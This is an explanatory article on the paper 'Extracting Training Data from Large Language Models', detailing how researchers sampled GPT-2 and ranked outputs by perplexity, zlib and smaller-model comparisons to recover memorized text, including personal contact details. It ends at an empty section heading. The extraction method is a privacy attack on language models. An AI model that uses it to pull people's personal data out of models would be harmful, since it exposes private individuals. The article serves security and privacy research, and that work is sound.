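# "Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models": the 2021 paper that recovered memorized text from GPT-2

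## What the authors set out to test and what they counted as memorized

*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), by Nicholas Carlini, Florian Tramèr and ten co-authors, is a computer security paper about GPT-2, a text-writing program that the company OpenAI released in 2019. The authors showed that someone who could only query GPT-2 could get it to output hundreds of passages of its training data word for word. Some contained the names, phone numbers and email addresses of real people, and some appeared on only one of the millions of web pages in the training data.

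The authors posted the paper in December 2020 and presented it at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2021. Four of the twelve worked at Google, and the others came from Stanford, UC Berkeley, Northeastern, Harvard, Apple and OpenAI, which developed GPT-2. According to the paper's list of contributions, Tramèr, then at Stanford, helped write the definitions of memorization, wrote code with Carlini and Ariel Herbert-Voss to generate text and check it, and was one of four authors who went through the results by hand. He is not listed among the six who proposed the research question.

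### How a language model works

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next token, given the tokens before it. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 of them. Carlini (2020), in *Privacy Considerations in Large Language Models*, a post on Google's research blog, gives the example "Mary had a little…", where a language model will give the token "lamb" a high probability. Multiplying these probabilities together, one token after another, gives the probability of a whole text:

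$$\Pr(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\Pr(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

The program generates text by picking a token, adding it to the end, and running the model again on the longer text. It can pick each token at random in proportion to the probabilities, or always pick the most probable one (greedy sampling). The text a user supplies for the model to continue is called the prefix.

The probabilities come from a neural network, which is a very long formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training means adjusting the parameters until the training text becomes as probable as possible. Researchers track progress with the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to a text:

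$$\text{loss}=-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log f_\theta(x_i\mid x_{<i})$$

Here $x_{<i}$ stands for all the tokens before $x_i$, $\theta$ for the parameters, and $f_\theta$ for the probability that the network computes with them. A low loss means good predictions. Carlini and colleagues point out that a network could achieve the lowest possible loss on the training data by memorizing which token follows every prefix. Developers, however, want a model that can predict text outside its training data.

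Developers hold back some text from training to check for overfitting. A model has overfitted if its loss is much lower on the training text than on the held-back text. This typically happens when developers make many full passes, or epochs, over a small dataset. Overfitting is a natural warning sign of memorization, since a model that has memorized its training text will do far better on it than on new text.

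### The belief under test

The largest language models of 2020 showed little overfitting. Their developers removed duplicate documents from enormous datasets and often trained for only one epoch. GPT-2 was trained for about 12 epochs on 40 gigabytes of text, yet its training loss was only about 10% below its test loss. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-2, Radford, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI reported that all their models "still underfit" the data, because more training was still improving their predictions on held-out text. Many people concluded that models like these do not significantly memorize particular documents.

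As an example of this view, Carlini and colleagues quote a remark that the copying of any given work is "likely to be, at most, *de minimis*", a legal term for too little to matter. The remark comes from *USPTO Request for Comments on Intellectual Property Protection for Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2020), a comment that Kit Walsh of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, sent to the US Patent and Trademark Office. It is a slightly awkward example, because Walsh was writing about copyright infringement and based her argument on the sheer number of works in the training data, without mentioning overfitting. She did use GPT-2 as her running example, and wrote that its output is typically not a quotation from the training data, which is compatible with all of the paper's findings.

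Earlier research, which the authors cite, had established that overfitting is *sufficient* for a model to leak information about its training data. That does not mean a model with little overfitting has memorized nothing. Training and test loss are averages over whole datasets, so they can hide a few extreme cases. The authors claimed that certain worst-case training examples have abnormally low loss even though training examples as a group do not.

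A small gap between the average loss on training documents and on new text can hide many memorized documents. Suppose GPT-2 had memorized 1,000 of its roughly 8 million training documents perfectly, so that their loss was zero, and did no better on the rest than on new text. If all documents were equally long and equally hard to predict, the average training loss would fall by one part in 8,000, which is too little to notice. On the same assumptions, the actual gap of 10% could reflect 800,000 perfectly memorized documents. There is no reason to think the true number is anywhere near that, but the loss gap alone cannot rule it out.

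### Earlier work with planted secrets

Carlini had already found memorization without overfitting in much smaller models. In *The Secret Sharer* (2018, presented at USENIX Security in 2019), Carlini, Liu and colleagues planted made-up secrets, which they called canaries, in training data and tested whether the model had memorized them. In one experiment, they added the sentence "My social security number is 078-05-1120" to 5 megabytes of financial news and trained a model of about 600,000 parameters on the result, stopping before it overfit. The model completed the number when given the start of the sentence and the first two to four digits.

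Completion is a crude test, because a model can have absorbed a secret partially. The team therefore devised a finer measure, exposure. Take the canary "The random number is 281265017". There are a billion nine-digit numbers that could have stood in its place. Rank all billion sentences by the probability that the model gives them, and see where the real canary lands:

$$\text{exposure}=\log_2|\mathcal{R}|-\log_2(\text{rank})$$

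$\mathcal{R}$ is the set of all possible versions of the canary. With a billion versions, the one ranked first has an exposure of about 30, the maximum, and this canary ranked first. An exposure of 3 would have put it in the top eighth. Researchers still use canaries and exposure. For instance, *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) uses them to study fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model.

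Two results from Carlini, Liu and colleagues bear directly on the belief about overfitting, because they show memorization occurring during ordinary learning in the models tested. When they trained on a tenth of the financial news, the canary already had an exposure of 3 after one epoch and 8 after three. When they deliberately trained a model for too long, exposure peaked at epoch 10, when test loss was lowest, and did not rise further once overfitting began.

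The same team also tested Smart Compose, Google's system for completing sentences in emails, which was trained on billions of word sequences. The model showed no sign of having memorized very rare canaries. Even a canary inserted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only 10, far too low to extract it. A reader in 2020 could reasonably have taken this as a sign that memorization becomes less of a problem at larger scale.

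Someone who plants a canary also knows its wording in advance and can list every alternative. The researchers who used canaries also recovered three of ten real credit card and social security numbers from the emails of the bankrupt energy company Enron, but they knew the format of these numbers and searched only strings that fit it. The GPT-2 study had no planted sentence, known format or list of alternatives. The model could generate unlimited text, in which a few passages might be copies, so the authors needed a definition of memorization that applied to any text.

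### Extractable strings and k-eidetic memorization

In a loose sense, a language model has to memorize some things, such as how words are spelled. When Carlini and colleagues gave GPT-2 the prefix "My address is 1 Main Street, San Francisco CA", it continued with 94107, a correct zip code for the city. Few people would call that a privacy breach. The researchers wanted to isolate unintended memorization, and they did so in two steps.

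The first step, Definition 1, says when a model contains a string in a form that someone can get out. Take a string $s$ that is $N$ tokens long. The definition calls it *extractable* from a model $f_\theta$ when some prefix $c$ makes $s$ the model's most probable continuation of that length:

$$s=\underset{|s'|=N}{\arg\max}\;f_\theta(s'\mid c)$$

Here $s'$ runs over all strings of $N$ tokens. Nobody can compute this exactly for long strings, because a string of $N$ tokens has $50{,}257^N$ possible continuations to compare. The paper therefore allows a practical substitute, such as greedy sampling, that reflects how people generate text with the model. One successful prefix proves that a string is extractable, but no number of failed attempts proves that it isn't, since another prefix might work.

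The second step, Definition 2, brings in rarity. A string $s$ is *k-eidetic memorized*, for $k\geq 1$, if it is extractable and no more than $k$ of the documents in the training set $X$ contain it:

$$\left|\{d\in X : d\text{ contains }s\}\right|\leq k$$

"Eidetic" is the technical word for photographic memory. The smaller the $k$, the more striking the memorization, and the more likely it is to be unintended. The authors set no threshold for $k$. The spelling of a common word occurs in a vast number of documents, so it counts as $k$-eidetic only for a very large $k$, and memorizing it is harmless. The zip code's $k$ could be small or large, depending on how many web pages mention it.

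Contact details are the clear case. Wallace, Tramèr and colleagues (2021), in *Does GPT-2 know your phone number?*, a blog post about the paper, describe a man they call Peter W. After a short snippet of Internet text, GPT-2 produced his work address, email address, phone number and fax number, all correct. Those details appear in just a few documents on the Internet, so they meet the definition for a small $k$. (Their answer to the question in their title, for a typical reader, was "Most likely not.")

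$k$ counts the documents that contain a string, and for GPT-2 a document is a whole web page. A string that appears a hundred times on one page, and nowhere else, still has $k=1$. The word "eidetic" suggests recall after a single glance, but a string with $k=1$ can come up many times in training. In his blog post, Carlini imagines a single document that repeats "Mary had a little wombat" many times, after which a model might well predict "wombat". He adds that when the authors traced personal details to a single document, that document usually contained them several times. Training also goes over the same pages repeatedly. In 12 passes over the data, a string that occurs only once comes up about 12 times, and one that occurs ten times on a page comes up about 120 times.

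A small $k$ is also an imperfect measure of harm. The authors give the example of a company whose private documents repeatedly mention an unreleased product. The product's name has a large $k$ but is still secret. The definition ignores length too, although they agree that memorizing a longer string is worse.

The authors acknowledge the definition's most serious flaw in a footnote. Many language models will repeat a sentence when told to. The instruction plus the sentence is a prefix, and the sentence is then the most probable continuation. Under Definition 1, every string is therefore extractable, including strings that were never in the training data. Banning exact repetition would not help, since a user could supply the sentence in capitals and ask for it in lower case. The authors kept the definition but avoided the problem in practice by using prefixes of at most ten tokens. A prefix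 that short cannot contain a passage of a couple of hundred tokens, so a long verbatim copy in the output must come from somewhere else. This protects the experiment well enough, but the formal definition remains broader than what the authors measured. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) calls the same idea "extractable memorization".

### The attacker and the target

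Carlini and colleagues assumed an attacker who could have the model generate text and could submit any text to learn what probability the model gave it, but who could not see the model's parameters or intermediate calculations. They considered this realistic because OpenAI was already offering GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, through this kind of interface. Users of an ordinary chatbot have less access, since they see the answers but not the probabilities.

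Their attacker also tries to extract any memorized text, rather than text about a particular person. An attack counts as stronger if it yields more passages, longer ones, or ones with a lower $k$. The authors acknowledged that targeting a specific person could do more harm, but said they did not want to build a tool for that. Their results therefore don't show how hard it would be to extract a specific person's phone number. Memorized text can also appear without an attack. The authors found at least one memorized training example among 1,000 GPT-3 samples that OpenAI had published.

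"Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models" targets GPT-2, mainly its largest version, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Radford and colleagues collected GPT-2's training data from pages linked on the discussion site Reddit, keeping only links with a score of at least 3 from other users' votes. After cleaning, slightly over 8 million documents remained. They removed duplicate documents but not repeated text within a document, so a page that repeated the same line a hundred times kept all the repetitions.

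The authors chose GPT-2 for two reasons. The first was ethical. The model was public and its training data came from the open web, so anything they extracted was already public. An attack does the most damage when the model is available and the data is private, and Carlini explains that they avoided such a model because the research itself could have hurt people. The second reason was scientific. OpenAI had described how it collected the dataset but had never released it, so the authors could not tune their attack to its contents, even by accident. This also meant they could not look up whether a passage was in the training data, so they had to search the web for it and then ask OpenAI.

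## How the authors generated, ranked and checked candidate text

The attack on GPT-2 first generates a large amount of text, then predicts which parts are copied from the training data. The second step is a form of membership inference, which means predicting whether a given text was in a model's training data. Carlini and colleagues started with the simplest version of both steps, and most of their later work addressed its failures.

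### The first attempt

The authors had the largest GPT-2 model write 200,000 samples of exactly 256 tokens, or about 200 words each. They gave it nothing to continue except a special token that marks the start of a text. At each step they kept the 40 most probable next tokens, set the probability of every other token to zero, rescaled the 40 so that their probabilities added up to one again, and picked one at random. The paper calls this top-$n$ sampling, with $n=40$. (Most researchers write top-$k$, but the authors needed the letter $k$ for their definition of memorization.)

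They hoped that the text GPT-2 rated most probable would turn out to be memorized, so they sorted the samples by perplexity:

$$\text{perplexity}=e^{\,\text{loss}/n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the sample, so the exponent is the average loss per token. If the model gives every token a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is $1/0.5=2$, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens at every step. The lowest possible value is 1, which occurs when the model gives every token a probability of 1. Because perplexity depends on the average loss, a four-token text with three tokens at a probability of 1 and one at 1/16 also has a perplexity of 2.

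Sorting by perplexity turned up memorized text, including the entire MIT license, a standard software license, and the user guidelines of a streaming site called Vaughn Live. But such licenses occur thousands of times in the training data, and the authors thought that everything they found this way had probably appeared there many times. None of it was $k$-eidetic for a small $k$.

The attempt failed in two ways. The samples were too alike, with several hundred of the 200,000 repeating the Vaughn Live guidelines. The ranking also produced many false positives, samples with low perplexity that GPT-2 had not memorized. Most of them repeated a phrase over and over, such as "I love you. I love you…". After a few repetitions the next one is easy to predict, whether or not the text appears on any web page. If the first 12 tokens of such a sample have a probability of 0.1 each and the other 244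 have a probability of 0.99 each, the perplexity is about 1.12, which would put the sample near the top of the list.

### Three ways of generating text

Plain top-40 sampling produces only text that is probable from its first token onward, which seriously limits a search for rare passages. GPT-2 might continue an odd line from a log file perfectly but almost never begin a text with that line. If the line opened with five tokens that each had a probability of 1 in 100, it would come up once in 10 billion samples. If any of the five fell outside the top 40, it would never come up.

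The authors kept plain sampling as one of their methods and added a second that makes the opening more random. Before GPT-2 produces probabilities, its network computes a score $z_i$ for each possible next token. Dividing all the scores by a number $t$, the temperature, changes how sharply the probabilities differ:

$$\Pr(i)=\frac{\exp(z_i/t)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/t)}$$

If two tokens' scores differ by 5, the higher-scoring token is 148 times as likely as the other at the normal temperature of 1, but only 1.65 times as likely at a temperature of 10. Unusual openings therefore become common at the higher temperature.

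If the temperature stayed high throughout, GPT-2 would stray from any memorized passage it had started. If it had only those two tokens to choose from at each step, its chance of picking the higher-scoring one ten times in a row would be about 94% at a temperature of 1 and less than 1% at a temperature of 10. The authors therefore lowered the temperature from 10 to 1 over the first 20 tokens and left it at 1 for the rest.

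This still misses some openings that occur on real web pages, so the third method took its openings from such pages. The authors downloaded pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and removed the HTML, JavaScript and repeated lines, which left 50 megabytes of text. They drew a random stretch of 5 to 10 tokens from this text as a prefix, and GPT-2 continued it with top-40 sampling.

The authors chose Common Crawl because OpenAI had collected GPT-2's training pages differently, by following links from Reddit. Some pages could still be in both collections. The authors acknowledge in a footnote that this would be a way of "cheating", since they would be giving the model the beginnings of its own training passages. They argue that such overlap is rare and that prompts of 5 to 10 tokens reveal little. A real attacker could do the same, since anyone can download Common Crawl.

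Each method produced 200,000 samples, for a total of 600,000. Plain sampling gave 2.6% near-duplicates. The falling temperature reduced this to 0.6%, as intended, but web prefixes gave 7.1%, even though the authors had added them to increase variety. Perhaps many different prefixes led GPT-2 to produce the same memorized passages.

### Six ways of ranking it

Sampling more varied text doesn't stop repetitive samples such as "I love you. I love you…" from ranking highly. To separate memorized text from text that is easy to predict for some other reason, the authors compared GPT-2's perplexity with a second measure of how predictable the text is. A repeated phrase is predictable by almost any measure. If GPT-2 predicts a text very well but the text is hard to predict by the second measure, memorization becomes a good explanation.

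Two of the six rankings took their second measure from smaller versions of GPT-2, called Small and Medium. (The paper gives their sizes as 124 and 334 million parameters in one place, and as 117 and 345 million in another.) The score is the logarithm of the large model's perplexity divided by the logarithm of the smaller model's, and a low score suggests memorization. For example, a repeated phrase with a perplexity of 1.1 under both models would score 1. A passage with a perplexity of 1.5 under the large model and 20 under Small would score about 0.14, so it would rank as far more suspicious even though its perplexity under the large model is higher.

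Ideally, the comparison model would have been trained on entirely different documents, so that it would be unlikely to have memorized the same rare passages. Small and Medium were trained on the same data as the large model, but the authors conjectured that smaller models have less capacity to memorize and that some rare passages would be stored only in the large one. In his blog post, Carlini describes comparing two "equally accurate" models, but the large model also predicts ordinary text better than the smaller ones. A low score can therefore reflect this general advantage as well as memorization, so the authors still had to check each candidate.

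The comparison does not require a second language model. A file compressor such as zlib shortens text by exploiting its repetitions, so the size of the compressed text is a crude measure of how predictable it is. The authors divided the logarithm of GPT-2's perplexity by this size. Here is an example with invented numbers, for two samples that GPT-2 predicts equally well:

| | Perplexity | Log of perplexity | Compressed size | Score |
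|---|---|---|---|---|
| A repeated phrase | 1.5 | 0.405 | 60 bytes | 0.0068 |
| A varied passage | 1.5 | 0.405 | 600 bytes | 0.00068 |

The varied passage's score is ten times lower, so it ranks as more suspicious. zlib could barely shorten it, yet GPT-2 predicted it easily, perhaps because of its training data. The varied passage would also outrank the "I love you" sample, which has a perplexity of 1.12 and would score about 0.002 if it compressed to 60 bytes. The paper measures compressed size in bits instead of bytes, which divides every score by eight and leaves the order unchanged.

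Another ranking needs only GPT-2. The authors converted each sample to lower case and compared its perplexity before and after. If GPT-2 has memorized a headline with its capital letters, lowercasing can make the same words much harder to predict. The measure doesn't work for text without capitals, because lowercasing leaves it unchanged.

The remaining two rankings involve no comparison. One uses plain perplexity, as in the first attempt. The other uses the lowest perplexity of any 50 consecutive tokens in the sample, which can reveal a short memorized passage inside otherwise original text. Suppose GPT-2 gives 50 consecutive memorized tokens a probability of 0.95 each and the other 206 tokens a probability of 0.1 each. The whole sample has an unremarkable perplexity of 6.4, but its lowest 50-token window has a perplexity of 1.05. The authors chose 50 tokens after a search they call "cursory".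 Using a window doesn't exclude repeated phrases, which have low perplexity in any stretch.

### Selecting 1,800 candidates

Three ways of generating text and six ways of ranking it make 18 combinations. For each one, the authors took the 1,000 most suspicious samples and chose 100 of them to check, which gave 1,800 candidates. They favored samples near the top of the ranking but included some from further down. The share of the 100 candidates that came from the top $r$ places was

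$$\sqrt{r/1000}$$

Half of the candidates therefore came from the top 250, and about 13 came from the bottom 250. The hit rates below apply to this mixture. If the rankings work at all, an attacker who took only the top 100 samples would probably get a higher hit rate.

The authors also removed near-duplicates while selecting samples, so that copies of the same license would not count as separate successes. They listed every run of three consecutive words in each sample, including repeats. For example, "my name my name my name" has four runs, two each of "my name my" and "name my name". They treated a sample as a duplicate if it shared at least half of its runs with another sample.

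### Checking them against the web and the training data

One of four authors examined each candidate and searched Google for parts of it. If a "non-trivial" part matched a web page exactly, that author marked the candidate as memorized. The paper sets no minimum length for "non-trivial", so the decision depended partly on the author's judgment.

A web search is an imperfect check because it can find a page that was never in GPT-2's training data, or miss one that was if the page has disappeared or Google has not indexed it. The authors found several web addresses in GPT-2's output that led to live pages, but they could not locate the source of these addresses and did not count them as memorized.

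They then sent all 1,800 candidates to GPT-2's creators at OpenAI, who compared them with the training data. OpenAI used approximate matching because the same text can be split into tokens in more than one way. A candidate passed if all the three-token runs in its memorized passage occurred close together in the training data. This check catches the web search's most obvious error, which is matching a page outside the training data. But it can accept a passage whose pieces occur near each other in a different order, so it does not prove word-for-word copying on its own. The exact match on Google addresses this weakness by showing that the passage exists in that form on at least one page.

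The authors write that OpenAI's matching "eliminates false negatives, but has false positives", but also that it cannot detect memorized samples they had missed. The two statements are compatible if the matching worked only on passages that an author had already picked out. For example, a sample with 30 copied words among 170 new ones would not match any document as a whole, so someone would have to notice the copied words first. The number of confirmed passages is therefore more likely to be too low than too high. OpenAI also ran a separate exact search for the authors to count how often some strings occurred in the data.

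### Which methods worked best

The authors confirmed 604 of the 1,800 candidates as memorized. The table gives the number of hits among the 100 candidates for each combination, as Carlini and colleagues report them:

| Ranking measure | Plain top-40 sampling | Falling temperature | Web prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 9 | 3 | 39 |
| Comparison with GPT-2 Small | 41 | 42 | 58 |
| Comparison with GPT-2 Medium | 38 | 33 | 45 |
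| zlib compression | 59 | 46 | 67 |
| Lowercased text | 53 | 22 | 60 |
| Best 50-token window | 33 | 28 | 58 |
| Distinct memorized samples | 191 | 140 | 273 |

The paper gives an overall success rate of 33.5%, or 604 divided by 1,800. This is slightly too low, because several rankings often picked the same sample and the paper counts each sample only once in the 604. The 18 cells add up to 734 hits, or 41%. The three column totals, one for each way of generating text, add up to exactly 604, so either no passage turned up under two ways of generating text or the total counts such passages twice.

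Each cell covers only 100 candidates, so a difference of ten points between two cells could easily be chance. The patterns that hold across the table are more trustworthy. Web prefixes gave the most hits with every ranking, and zlib gave the most with every way of generating text. Plain perplexity came last in every column, which confirms the authors' diagnosis of their first attempt. It did much better with web prefixes, perhaps because GPT-2 is less likely to repeat itself when it starts from real text.

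Sampling with a falling temperature produced the most varied samples but the fewest memorized ones, so variety alone was not enough. One plausible reason is that 20 nearly random tokens often form an opening that appears in no real document, which leaves GPT-2 with no memorized text to continue.

GPT-2 Small was a better comparison than Medium in all three columns. Each gap is too small to mean much on its own, but the direction fits the authors' conjecture. If Medium has memorized more of the same passages than Small, it will also predict them well, and the contrast with the large model will disappear.

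These figures depend on how much text four people could check. The 604 confirmed samples are 0.1% of the 600,000 that GPT-2 generated, but the authors never examined the vast majority of the rest. They call 0.1% "likely an extremely loose lower bound" on how often GPT-2's output contained memorized text. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* later used automatic matching to test whether attacks like this one had extracted far more training data than anyone had been able to verify.

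The hit rates also don't account for rarity, although the authors had defined a stronger attack partly as one that finds passages with a smaller $k$. By that standard zlib looks weaker. Of its 172 hits, 40 were news and 31 were licenses or similar notices, and the authors describe much of what it found as common text. This makes sense, because zlib compression doesn't depend on how common a text is on the web. A license is varied enough to compress poorly, so the zlib comparison flags it as readily as a passage from a single obscure page. GPT-2 Small, however, was trained on the same thousands of copies of the license as the large model and can predict it too, so comparing the two models is less likely to flag it. The comparison with Small found 13 memorized samples containing random-looking strings, such as long identification codes, while the comparison with Medium found 10 and zlib found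 one.

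## What GPT-2 had memorized, and how the authors disclosed it

Most of the 604 memorized samples were ordinary web text, such as headlines, error logs, licenses and passages from the Bible and the Quran. Carlini and colleagues sorted them by hand into 18 categories:

| Category | Samples | Category | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and international news | 109 | Contact details | 32 |
| Log files and error reports | 79 | Code | 31 |
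| Licenses, terms of use, copyright notices | 54 | Configuration files | 30 |
| Lists of named items (games, countries) | 54 | Religious texts | 25 |
| Forum or wiki entries | 53 | Pseudonyms | 15 |
| Working web addresses | 50 | Donald Trump tweets and quotes | 12 |
| Named individuals outside the news | 46 | Web forms | 11 |
| Promotional content | 45 | Technology news | 11 |
| Random-looking strings | 35 | Lists of numbers | 10 |

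The counts add up to 702 because some samples belong to more than one category. Many of the news samples came from The Hill, an American news site, and most of these were lists of headlines separated by vertical bars. The lists began with two words run together, such as "TrumpJesuit", and ended with "MORE". The authors found "TrumpJesuit" in no other context on the web, and they think such oddities probably helped GPT-2 memorize the pages.

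Some categories are better evidence of memorization than others. Nearly ten samples just count upwards from some number, and a model that has learned to count could write a list that matches a web page without having memorized the page. Random-looking strings are harder to explain by luck or general skill. The authors found 21 random number sequences with at least 50 bits of entropy, so at least $2^{50}$ strings, or about a million billion, would have fit the format. If each of the 600,000 samples had contained one random guess, the chance of hitting a particular string would have been about one in two billion. The authors estimated the entropy from each string's format, but the estimate would have to be very far off for luck to be a good explanation.

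The samples were 256 tokens long only because the authors stopped generating there. They later had GPT-2 continue some of them, using a method similar to beam search, which tracks several probable continuations at each step instead of choosing a single token. This recovered a complete 1,450-line source file from the code-sharing site GitHub. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-2, given the first two lines of a configuration file for the video game *Dirty Bomb*, wrote the remaining 1,446 lines with more than 99% of the characters correct.

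Copies this long matter for copyright. OpenAI had made an argument similar to Kit Walsh's in the same patent office consultation, writing that well-constructed AI systems generally do not reproduce any nontrivial part of a particular work unaltered. Wallace and colleagues, one of whom worked at OpenAI, replied that their findings seem to weaken this argument, though they granted that it is not the only legal defense of training on copyrighted text. They also gave GPT-3 the beginning of a chapter of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*, and it reproduced about 240 words before its first mistake. Copied code raised a further problem because GPT-2 almost never included the author's name or the license terms, which are often in a separate file.

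The most sensitive categories are fairly small. Names of individuals appeared in 46 samples, not counting people in national and international news. Contact details appeared in 32 samples, 16 for businesses and 16 for private individuals. Wallace and colleagues write that about 13% of the memorized samples contained names or contact details. That figure seems to be 46 plus 32, divided by the 604 memorized samples, which would count a sample twice if it contained both a name and a phone number.

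### Why 0.1% is not a memorization rate

The 604 samples, or 0.1% of those that GPT-2 generated, are a lower bound on how much of its output was copied. The true share may be much higher. In the authors' first attempt, copies of a single text, the user guidelines of Vaughn Live, made up more than 0.1% of the samples. In the main experiment, the authors removed near-duplicates before counting, so repeated copies like these add almost nothing to the 604.

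No one can work out the true share of memorized text in GPT-2's output from the 1,800 candidates either. About a third of them were memorized, but each came from the top 1,000 places of a ranking, where memorized text should be most common. An ordinary user's chance of seeing memorized text could also differ from the share in these samples, because the authors designed two of their three ways of generating text to produce more of it.

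The 0.1% has even less to do with the share of the *training data* that GPT-2 had memorized. The 604 samples, at about 200 words each, contain at most about 120,000 words, or less than a megabyte of a 40-gigabyte dataset. Even if all 1,800 candidates had been copied in full, they would have come to less than three megabytes.

### What "just one document" means

In the abstract, Carlini and colleagues list personal details, chat logs, code and identification codes called UUIDs, and write that each of these sequences appeared in "just *one* document" of the training data. This is exactly right for some of their finds. Software generates UUIDs at random so that no two things get the same label. GPT-2 reproduced one that the authors could find on only three web pages, and that appeared in just one training document. The usernames of six people in a chat log also appeared in just one training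 document.

Wallace and colleagues found Peter W.'s contact details on six web pages, but none of the authors says how many training documents contained them.

Even when a memorized string did appear in only one document, it could be repeated many times there. The paper lists nine random strings, 10 to 87 characters long, that GPT-2 reproduced from a single document each. Each string occurred between 10 and 311 times in its document, so GPT-2 processed it roughly 120 to 3,700 times over the whole of training. The authors don't report how often the UUID occurred on its page, so the paper has no confirmed example of GPT-2 memorizing a string that occurred only once in the data.

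A string can easily be repeated many times without anyone intending it. Some of the memorized web addresses came from emails of the political adviser John Podesta, which WikiLeaks published in 2016. Replies to an email often include the earlier messages, so a link sent once can appear dozens of times in one document. Still, ten occurrences are very few in a dataset of 8 million documents, and most people would not expect a model to memorize a string that rare.

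### The Reddit-link experiment

The authors also tested how often a string has to occur before GPT-2 memorizes it. Carlini had studied this with canaries, sentences planted in the training data, but these may not represent natural text. The authors instead found natural canaries on one page of Pastebin, a site where people post plain text. Someone had made the page to tag Reddit users who often posted on certain topics, and it repeated some links to Reddit discussions many times. OpenAI confirmed that the authors' counts were within 5% of the true ones.

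Each link ended with a six-character code and a title. The authors gave GPT-2 the text that came before the code and generated 10,000 continuations. They counted a link as memorized if at least one continuation reproduced it exactly. GPT-2 was very unlikely to guess a link by chance, since six letters or digits allow about two billion codes and the title had to match as well. If a link failed this test, the authors made the task easier by also supplying the code and using beam search to find the rest.

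They ran both tests on three sizes of GPT-2. The paper gives results for 13 of the links:

| Times on the page | Largest model | Medium | Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| 359 | yes | yes | only with code |
| 113 | yes | yes | no |
| 76 | yes | only with code | no |
| 72 | yes | no | no |
| 64 | yes | yes | no |
| 56 | yes | yes | no |
| 51 | yes | only with code | no |
| 51 | yes | only with code | no |
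| 35 | yes | only with code | no |
| 33 | yes | no | no |
| 17, 17 and 8 | no | no | no |

The largest model produced every link that occurred 33 times or more, and Small produced none of them without help. The authors write that Medium memorized half of the links, but their table marks only four of these ten as memorized, plus four more that it completed when given the code.

Since the three models were trained on the same data, this is good evidence that larger models memorize more. How much more is uncertain. The authors write in the paper that the largest model memorized over 18 times as much as Small in this experiment, while Carlini's blog post gives a factor of 10. The table shows ten links for the largest model and one for Small, which Small completed only with help. The higher figure may include links that the table leaves out, but Small had so few successes that one more or one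 fewer could change the ratio a great deal.

The figure of 33 occurrences, or about 400 over the whole of training, is not a general threshold for memorization either. GPT-2 reproduced a random 87-character string that occurred only 10 times but failed on two links that occurred 17 times. GPT-2 Medium reproduced the links with 56 and 64 occurrences but not the one with 72, even with the code. Repetition clearly helps, but the wording of the passage and the prompt also seem to matter.

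### How much depends on the prompt

The authors used the digits of pi to measure the effect of the prompt. When they gave GPT-2 "3.14159" and always took the most probable next token, it got the first 25 digits right. A method similar to beam search raised this to 500. Changing the prompt to "pi is 3.14159" gave 799 digits without any special search, and putting the first digits of the constant *e* in front gave 824.

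The 273 memorized samples that came from web prefixes were just as sensitive to the prompt. When the authors gave GPT-2 the same 5 to 10 tokens, it did not reliably reproduce any of the samples. When they gave it all the text before each memorized passage, it reproduced nearly all of them with high probability. GPT-2 had probably first generated new text, choosing each token partly at random, that happened to lead into the passage. The longer prompts stop before the passage starts, so GPT-2 was not merely repeating its prompt.

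GPT-2 must therefore have memorized more than the authors found, and they write that their work "vastly" underestimates the amount. But the same sensitivity makes it hard to extract a particular person's details, because someone has to find a prompt that produces them. Ariel Herbert-Voss, one of the two co-authors who worked at OpenAI, published preliminary figures in February 2021. According to The Register's *What happens when your massive text-generating neural net starts spitting out people's* (2021), about 20% of the time GPT-2 and GPT-3 gave something that looked like personal information. Phone numbers were valid only about 10% of the time, and attempts to get a specific person's number worked about 1% of the time.

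### Personal details out of context

Everything the authors confirmed as memorized came from the public web, but they argue that GPT-2 could still do harm by repeating it. They draw on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. Under this theory, using information outside the setting it was shared for can violate someone's privacy even if the information was never secret. The man in the paper's example had put his details online as the contact for a software project. A customer service chatbot built on GPT-2 might give them to a stranger who had asked about something else. Search engines also copy personal details, but Wallace and colleagues point out that search engines show these details only in a well-defined place, the search results.

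GPT-2 also attached real names to false stories. One sample was a news report about a woman's real murder that named a victim of an unrelated crime as the killer. Another began with a pornography producer's memorized Instagram biography, then wrongly described a fashion model as a pornographic actress. GPT-2 also made up chats about transgender rights between two real people. Their usernames appeared in only two places on the web, both private chat logs leaked as part of the Gamergate harassment campaign.

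The murder report does not count as $k$-eidetic memorization, because no training document contains both the name and the facts of the case. The definition therefore excludes what may be the paper's most harmful example. GPT-2 had memorized the name and the facts, but the accusation was new, so a filter that blocked only word-for-word copies could miss it.

The context of published text can also change over time. The authors found memorized text that had since disappeared from its original page, which they recognized only because Google still had a saved copy. Some of it was harmless, such as error logs from a faulty web server. But persuading a website to delete a page does not remove what a model has already learned from it. Wallace and colleagues call it a legal grey area whether laws that let people demand the deletion of their data would force a company to retrain its model.

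### Consent, masking and disclosure

Publishing the results meant showing some of this personal information, so the authors masked names, phone numbers and other identifying details in the paper. They told the man with the software project in advance that they wanted to use his case, and he gave his permission. Carlini writes in his blog post that the team contacted "individuals" whose data they had extracted and got their permission before referring to it. In the paper, the authors mention only their contact with the man, although 16 samples contained private individuals' contact details.

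The authors acknowledged that masking is only a partial remedy, since anyone could repeat the attack on GPT-2 and recover the details. They also published their code. They compared their decision to responsible disclosure, the computer security practice of reporting a flaw to those who can fix it before making it public. They wrote that this practice also causes some harm, but they believed the benefits of publishing were greater.

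The authors disclosed their findings to OpenAI, which almost certainly already knew of them. Herbert-Voss and another co-author, Tom Brown, worked there, and GPT-2's creators had checked the candidates against the training data. The authors don't say when they formally told the company, so it is unclear whether it had time to respond before publication. Delaying publication would have done little for GPT-2 anyway, because OpenAI could not recall the copies that people had already downloaded. The authors could not contact every other team training large models, and hoped the paper would start a discussion among them.

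### OpenAI's filter

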